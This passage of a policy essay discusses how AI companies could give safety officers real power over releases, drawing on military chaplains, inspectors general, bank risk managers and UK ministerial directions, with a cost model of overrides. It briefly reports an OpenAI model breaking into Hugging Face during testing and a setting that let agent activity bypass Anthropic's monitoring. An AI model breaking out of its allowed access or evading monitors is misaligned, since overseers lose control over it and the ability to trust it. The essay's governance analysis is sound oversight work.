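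That last finding is relevant to OpenAI, whose safety staff have been through at least four reorganizations since 2024. A new team that inherits the old one's files and duties does not automatically inherit its contacts or standing with engineers.

Both studies are small, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the obstacles staff met than of their influence on decisions. Much of the interviewees' work concerned problems such as bias in existing products, whereas staff who test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack have clearer thresholds to point to. The Astra decisions suggest that clearer thresholds help.

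The 2023 study also found that employees took personal risks when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalized groups. When Brundage left OpenAI, however, he told his colleagues that he thought people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. He had been a senior adviser whose job was to raise concerns, so his experience may not be a good guide for a junior engineer who notices that a test result is missing.

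## Structural features that would let AI safety staff change outcomes

The table below compares the four offices with people who can refuse approval. It includes one role not yet discussed, the UK accounting officer, who is usually the most senior civil servant in a government department and is personally responsible for how it spends public money. Under the government's guidance *Public spending* (2021), an accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is improper, unworkable or poor value can ask the minister for a formal order to go ahead, called a direction.

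| Role | Independence | Access | Power | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military chaplain | Low: the military pays and promotes chaplains | Very good, to people of every rank | Advice | Weak: opinion surveys and one well-documented failure |
| Organizational ombuds | Moderate in principle, but the employer can usually dismiss the ombuds | Good to worried staff; weaker to facts and decisions | Informal pressure | Weak: mostly ombuds' own reports |
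| Inspector general | High on paper, but the President or agency head can remove most of them | Legal right to records; often arrives after the decision | Investigates and publishes | Fairly good: several traced cases |
| Corporate ethics officer | Low, unless the board controls pay and dismissal | Varies widely | Advice, backed by the company's legal risk | Mixed: comparisons of companies and a traced failure |
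| Bank risk manager | Moderate: fixed salary, separate from sales | Sees risky loans before approval | Can refuse a loan | Strong: default rates on either side of the approval line |
| NASA's safety chief and chief engineer in 2006 | Moderate: outside the shuttle program, but under the administrator | Took part in the launch review | Could refuse to sign, subject to override | One traced case, in which the launch went ahead |
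| UK accounting officer | Moderate: a civil servant who works for the minister | Reviews major plans in advance | Can make the minister order the plan formally | Limited: a count of overrides, but not of plans that ministers dropped |

The evidence is strongest for the bank's risk managers, partly because loans are easier to study than the other decisions in the table. These managers were only moderately independent, but a rule kept risky loans from going through without them.

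No role does well in every column, so an AI company would have to combine features from several. Six look worth copying: early access to the decision, written answers to objections, sign-off power with recorded overrides, someone outside the company to report to, removal only with notice and reasons, and a confidential channel for staff.

### Early access to the decision

A safety officer with early access would see the plan for a large training run before the run starts, and get test results as soon as the chief executive does. Chaplains have this kind of access because they serve on the commander's staff, and the hospital trial suggests that timely advice can work even when the adviser has no power to enforce it. Timing is especially important at an AI company because a model can do damage before its release, as one of OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face during testing.

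Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run a single national project to build AI as capable as people. She suggests that technical staff report to leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, which would give leaders time to act. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

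AI companies work much faster than most organizations with conscience roles. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A six-week safety review would take more than a third of that. Berg's risk managers could answer within a day or two because they had seen thousands of similar loans, but a new model may have abilities nobody has tested before. The company can save some time by agreeing in advance which test results will delay a release, so nobody has to argue about the standard in the final week.

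An AI safety officer needs access to the company's systems, and can't rely on learning things by walking around as a chaplain can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a flaw that an assessor from the evaluation group METR found at Anthropic in March 2026. Changing one setting relabeled an AI agent's activity so that it bypassed the company's monitoring. Talking to worried staff would probably not have revealed this flaw.

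### Written answers and recorded overrides

Army chaplains record whether a commander accepted their formal advice, but the commander does not have to explain a refusal. An AI company could require its chief executive to explain in writing, before a release goes ahead, why the specific evidence behind the safety officer's objection should not stop it.

Having to give a reason can change what people do, even if they remain free to ignore the advice. In two US trials, a computer prompt asked doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections to justify it, and their answer went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which describes the pilot, says a blank answer would appear in the record as "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". The pilot found no significant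 effect, but in the larger trial the prompt cut inappropriate prescribing by seven percentage points relative to the comparison group, according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

A chief executive has far more at stake in a release than a doctor has in one prescription, and can ask lawyers to draft a convincing reason for going ahead. The lawyers may also advise the safety officer not to put objections in writing, because a court could later order the company to hand them over.

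Giving the safety officer sign-off power would go further. The chief executive or the board could still override a refusal, but they would have to accept the risk personally, as NASA's administrator did in 2006.

British ministers already work under a rule of this kind. Since 2011 the government has presumed that departments will publish directions, according to its *Ministerial Directions* page. The head of the national audit body receives a copy and informs a committee of Parliament. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that ministers gave 19 directions in 2020, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. It also observed that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn that a plan may be unworkable or poor value.

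That is encouraging, but a low number of directions is hard to interpret. Prospect's *No minister* points out that nobody knows how many plans officials talked ministers out of. Asking for a direction may harm the official's career, while ministers rarely suffer for giving one. A department with many bad plans could therefore still have few directions if its officials are afraid to ask for them.

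AI safety staff may have a further reason to keep quiet. Their employers often pay them partly in shares, and refusing a release could lower the value of those shares. The company could instead pay the safety officer a fixed salary, as Berg's bank paid its risk managers, but it might then have trouble hiring someone who could earn much more elsewhere.

### A recipient outside the company

An AI safety officer could have the right to send an unresolved objection to a regulator, much as inspectors general can report to Congress through the seven-day letter. The chief executive could add comments but not change the objection.

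An objection may contain information that would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies send most of their evidence about insider threats to regulators in confidence instead of publishing it. According to a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question, carried on the website Parallel Parliament, a British accounting officer shows a sensitive direction to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explains why it has to be confidential and when publication should become possible. An AI company could treat a sensitive override the same way.

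Companies may be able to adapt existing reports to carry safety staff's dissent to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that California, New York and the EU already require companies to send regulators some non-public reports about their internal use of AI. But a company that writes its own report can leave out an employee's dissent, so the safety officer would need the right to attach a statement.

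Outside assessors could also receive objections. Charnock and colleagues want them to work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The assessors would take their concerns to a senior safety executive, then to the board if the concerns were serious or unresolved, and to a government body if the company still failed to act.

Few people are qualified to do this work. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Assessors who stay a long time, however, may grow too close to the company, and employees may move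 sensitive conversations to places the assessors cannot see.

### Protecting the office and its sources

The notice rule for inspectors general did not stop President Trump from dismissing them, so an AI company would need to put a stronger one in the safety officer's contract. Only the board could dismiss the officer, and it would have to give 30 days' notice and specific written reasons. The officer would keep full access throughout the notice period. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests similar protection for ethics board members. Removing a member would require a special majority and a special reason, and the company could not remove anyone for the substance of a decision.

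Congress created most inspector general offices by law, so an agency head cannot abolish them. A contract would not give a safety team the same protection, because the company could still dissolve the team whenever it liked. The notice rule would therefore have to cover budget cuts, reorganizations and loss of access as well as dismissal. It should also cover the officer's unvested shares, since the threat of losing them could be more frightening than the threat of losing the job. The contract could require the company to hand over the shares immediately if it dismissed the officer without good reason.

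The officer would also need junior staff to come forward. The confidentiality that chaplains and ombuds offer would be harder to provide at an AI company, because only a few people may have access to an unreleased model and computer logs may show who used it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a representative argue an anonymous employee's case. She also wants the process to end in a resolution, so that leaders cannot file the complaint away without acting on it.

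Someone other than the safety officer should probably run this channel. An officer who refuses a release has to produce evidence and keep records, but an ombuds protects people by keeping as few records as possible.

### When leaders override a warning

A simple formula shows how these features could change a decision. Leaders override a warning when they expect delay to cost more than going ahead:

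D > qH + C

D is what the company loses by delaying. q is the probability that leaders assign to the warning being right, and H is the harm to the company if it is right. C is the harm to the company from the act of overriding the warning, whether or not the warning is right. It could include bad publicity, the resignation of respected staff or trouble with a regulator.

Suppose a safety officer warns that a new model could help criminals break into banks. Fixing the problem would delay the release by three months and cost the company $200 million. The chief executive thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the officer is right, in which case the company would lose $1 billion. The expected loss is therefore $50 million. If overriding the officer carries no penalty, the company releases the model.

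C alone would have to reach $150 million, or q alone would have to reach 20 percent, to change that decision. Several features together could change it with smaller increases. The figures in the table are invented, and each row keeps the features from the rows above it.

| Feature added | q | qH | C | qH + C | Decision if D is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: private advice only | 5% | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | Release |
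| Chief executive must answer in writing and sign the override | 5% | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million | Release |
| Outside testers confirm the officer's result | 12% | $120 million | $40 million | $160 million | Release |
| A regulator receives the override | 12% | $120 million | $90 million | $210 million | Delay |

Requiring a written answer might raise q as well as C. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes the antibiotic prompt as partly an attempt to change what doctors believed about the right treatment. Similarly, a chief executive who has to explain in writing why a test result does not matter may realize that it does. Outside testing can raise or lower q, and it should lower q if the officer is mistaken.

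Early access reduces D. If the officer had raised the problem before the company set a launch date, the fix might have cost only $80 million. A written answer and a signed override would then have been enough to make the company wait, because qH + C would be $90 million, more than the cost of the fix.

The formula assumes that delay removes the danger completely. If three months of work would only halve the risk, delay would prevent $60 million of expected harm in the last row, not $120 million. The total would fall to $150 million and the company would release the model.

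H also leaves out harm to everyone else. If the criminals would steal a further $4 billion from people who could not recover it from the company, those people's expected loss would be $200 million even at a 5 percent risk. Waiting would then be better for society but not for the company. Raising C can correct this, but it can also make the company too cautious. If outsiders had nothing to lose, a C above $150 million would make the company spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Legal liability is more precise because it makes the company pay only when the harm happens.

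A high C gives managers a reason to silence the officer. Suppose they could pay $20 million to transfer the officer before the refusal went on record. In the last row, they would pay that instead of the $90 million, which would lower the total to $140 million, and they would release the model. Recording overrides is therefore of limited use if the company can easily remove the officer.

Leaders also estimate q themselves, and a chief executive who badly wants a launch may persuade himself that q is 1 percent when it is 5 percent. He may not be the one who bears C, since a fine or a fall in the share price may hurt shareholders much more than it hurts him.

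Finally, D depends on competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. A pause that applied to everyone would reduce D because customers could not switch to a rival's newer model. Still, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 without any such agreement, so competition does not always keep a company from slowing down.

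### Proposals for AI companies

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for internal auditors who report to the board instead of the chief executive. They would check whether the company's risk management works. Gomez and colleagues would let them examine the rules for approving and overriding releases as well as the models. An auditor could pick ten past releases and check whether each objection reached the chief executive in time and whether anyone answered it.

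Gomez and colleagues expect audits of decision rules to be fairly cheap and to stay valid longer than tests of a model, because the rules change less often. That may be optimistic, because Anthropic was on the fifth version of its rules that year by July 2026. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the results depend on the auditors' skill, as the weak audits at Wells Fargo showed. Auditors at an AI company could easily discover that a chief executive had ignored objections, but would find it harder to show that he had answered them badly.

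An ethics board could include people from outside the company. Schuett and colleagues explain that a contract could make an external board's decisions binding. The contract might let the company's directors override the board, but only by the same majority that the board had reached. The only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

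Other ethics boards have ended badly. Google shut down its advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, and an AI company with that schedule could release several models between meetings.

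Alex Turner's proposal for Google, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, is more detailed. Its two main limits are that a person must control each use of force and that AI must not be used for bulk profiling of people who are not already under investigation. A seven-member review body would check contracts with military, police and intelligence agencies. At least four members would come from AI research teams and two from teams that serve government customers. The seventh would come from outside AI research, such as an expert on the law of war.

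The body would have ten business days to review a contract that might break either limit, starting when it had all the documents, and could extend the review by up to ten more. It could not block the contract, but if it found a breach, only the chief scientist or chief executive could decide to proceed, and would have to explain why in writing. One clause requires this explanation before a new contract goes ahead, but another, which the company's lawyers would probably prefer, allows 30 days for it.

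Each year, employees who work on AI would learn how many times leaders had overridden the body, but not the details. They could also ask about the status of a project they worked on. If leaders had overridden a finding against it, the company could not fire them for refusing to continue working on it. These provisions would raise C by making an override unpopular with staff who are hard to replace.

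The ten-day limit keeps D low, but the company can sign if the body has not issued a finding or asked for more time by the deadline. Members would spend at least a fifth of their time on reviews, so seven of them would do the work of at least 1.4 full-time people. Even with the minimum staff of four, a company with many government customers could easily overwhelm them.

Only the chief scientist could remove a member, and would have to give the other members a written explanation. Changing or closing the body, or cutting its budget, would require 30 days' notice to AI employees, and a closure notice would have to disclose any unresolved findings. That would make it hard to get rid of the body quietly, but a hostile chief scientist could still choose its members. Turner was counting on Jeff Dean, who left Google a few months later. Turner had planned for a departure by having the body's chair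 take over the chief scientist's powers.

A large majority of the body could also send a disputed finding to a committee of the company's board. Turner considered this one of the less important provisions and included it partly as something to give up in negotiations. The provision may deserve more protection, because it is the main way to get a finding past the executives who rejected it.

### One owner or everyone's job

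When one executive is clearly responsible for objecting, employees know whom to take concerns to and the board knows whom to question. The Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind to create such an executive post. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they name an owner for every major risk. One developer scored 90 percent for its management risk committee and zero for named owners, so a company can have a risk committee without naming who is responsible for each risk.

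The opposing view is that ethics should be part of everyone's work. Engineers often see a problem first, when it is still easy to fix, and they may pay less attention if they think someone else is watching for dangers. Schuett and colleagues raise this concern about ethics boards that help with risk assessments, although they think clear expectations and incentives could reduce it. Concentrating responsibility also makes it easier to remove, because a company can replace one troublesome executive faster than it can change the habits of several hundred engineers.

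Schuett describes a compromise that is popular in finance, the Three Lines Model. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal auditors report to the board on how well both are doing. At an AI company, every engineer would have a duty to look for dangers, but a named officer in the second group would decide whether to sign.

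That seems better than either extreme for release decisions, because a named person has to take responsibility for a refusal. Berg's study of bank loans offers some support, but no study appears to have compared the two approaches at AI companies.

### Company staff or government

Jackson wants governments, not AI companies, to decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes that regulators test models before release and have the power to pause those that exceed a predefined threshold. The California and New York laws do not give regulators that power.

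According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The government can act quickly, but an emergency order is a poor substitute for a settled procedure that would let staff raise concerns before a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal rules that month. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI wanted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center would have no power to block a model, and no answer by the deadline would count as approval, as with Turner's review body. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

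Either plan would need tests and assessors that do not yet exist. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system is escaping human control or improving itself. She also doubts that OpenAI's proposed deadline would mean much unless the center had enough staff to keep up with every release.

Supporters of internal roles can also argue that governments have their own interests. An administration that dismisses its own inspectors and presses AI companies for unrestricted military use may not welcome warnings from safety staff either. Company staff can also object much earlier than regulators. Under the Just Security proposal, regulators would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. By then, the developer's employees might have been using the model for months.

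But a regulator can count harm to the public that a company leaves out of H, and can make competitors wait too. Internal staff and regulators would probably work best together, because regulators would need insiders to tell them what a company's test results leave out, and insiders would have more reason to speak if the regulator could act. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government is in charge of development, but still recommends internal auditors, protected dissent and a board with legal authority to refuse new training runs.

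The order in which Congress makes these changes could matter a great deal. Khan warns that Congress might override state AI laws before the federal system is ready to replace them. If it overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules, safety staff in California could lose their protection against retaliation before any federal regulator could act on their warnings.
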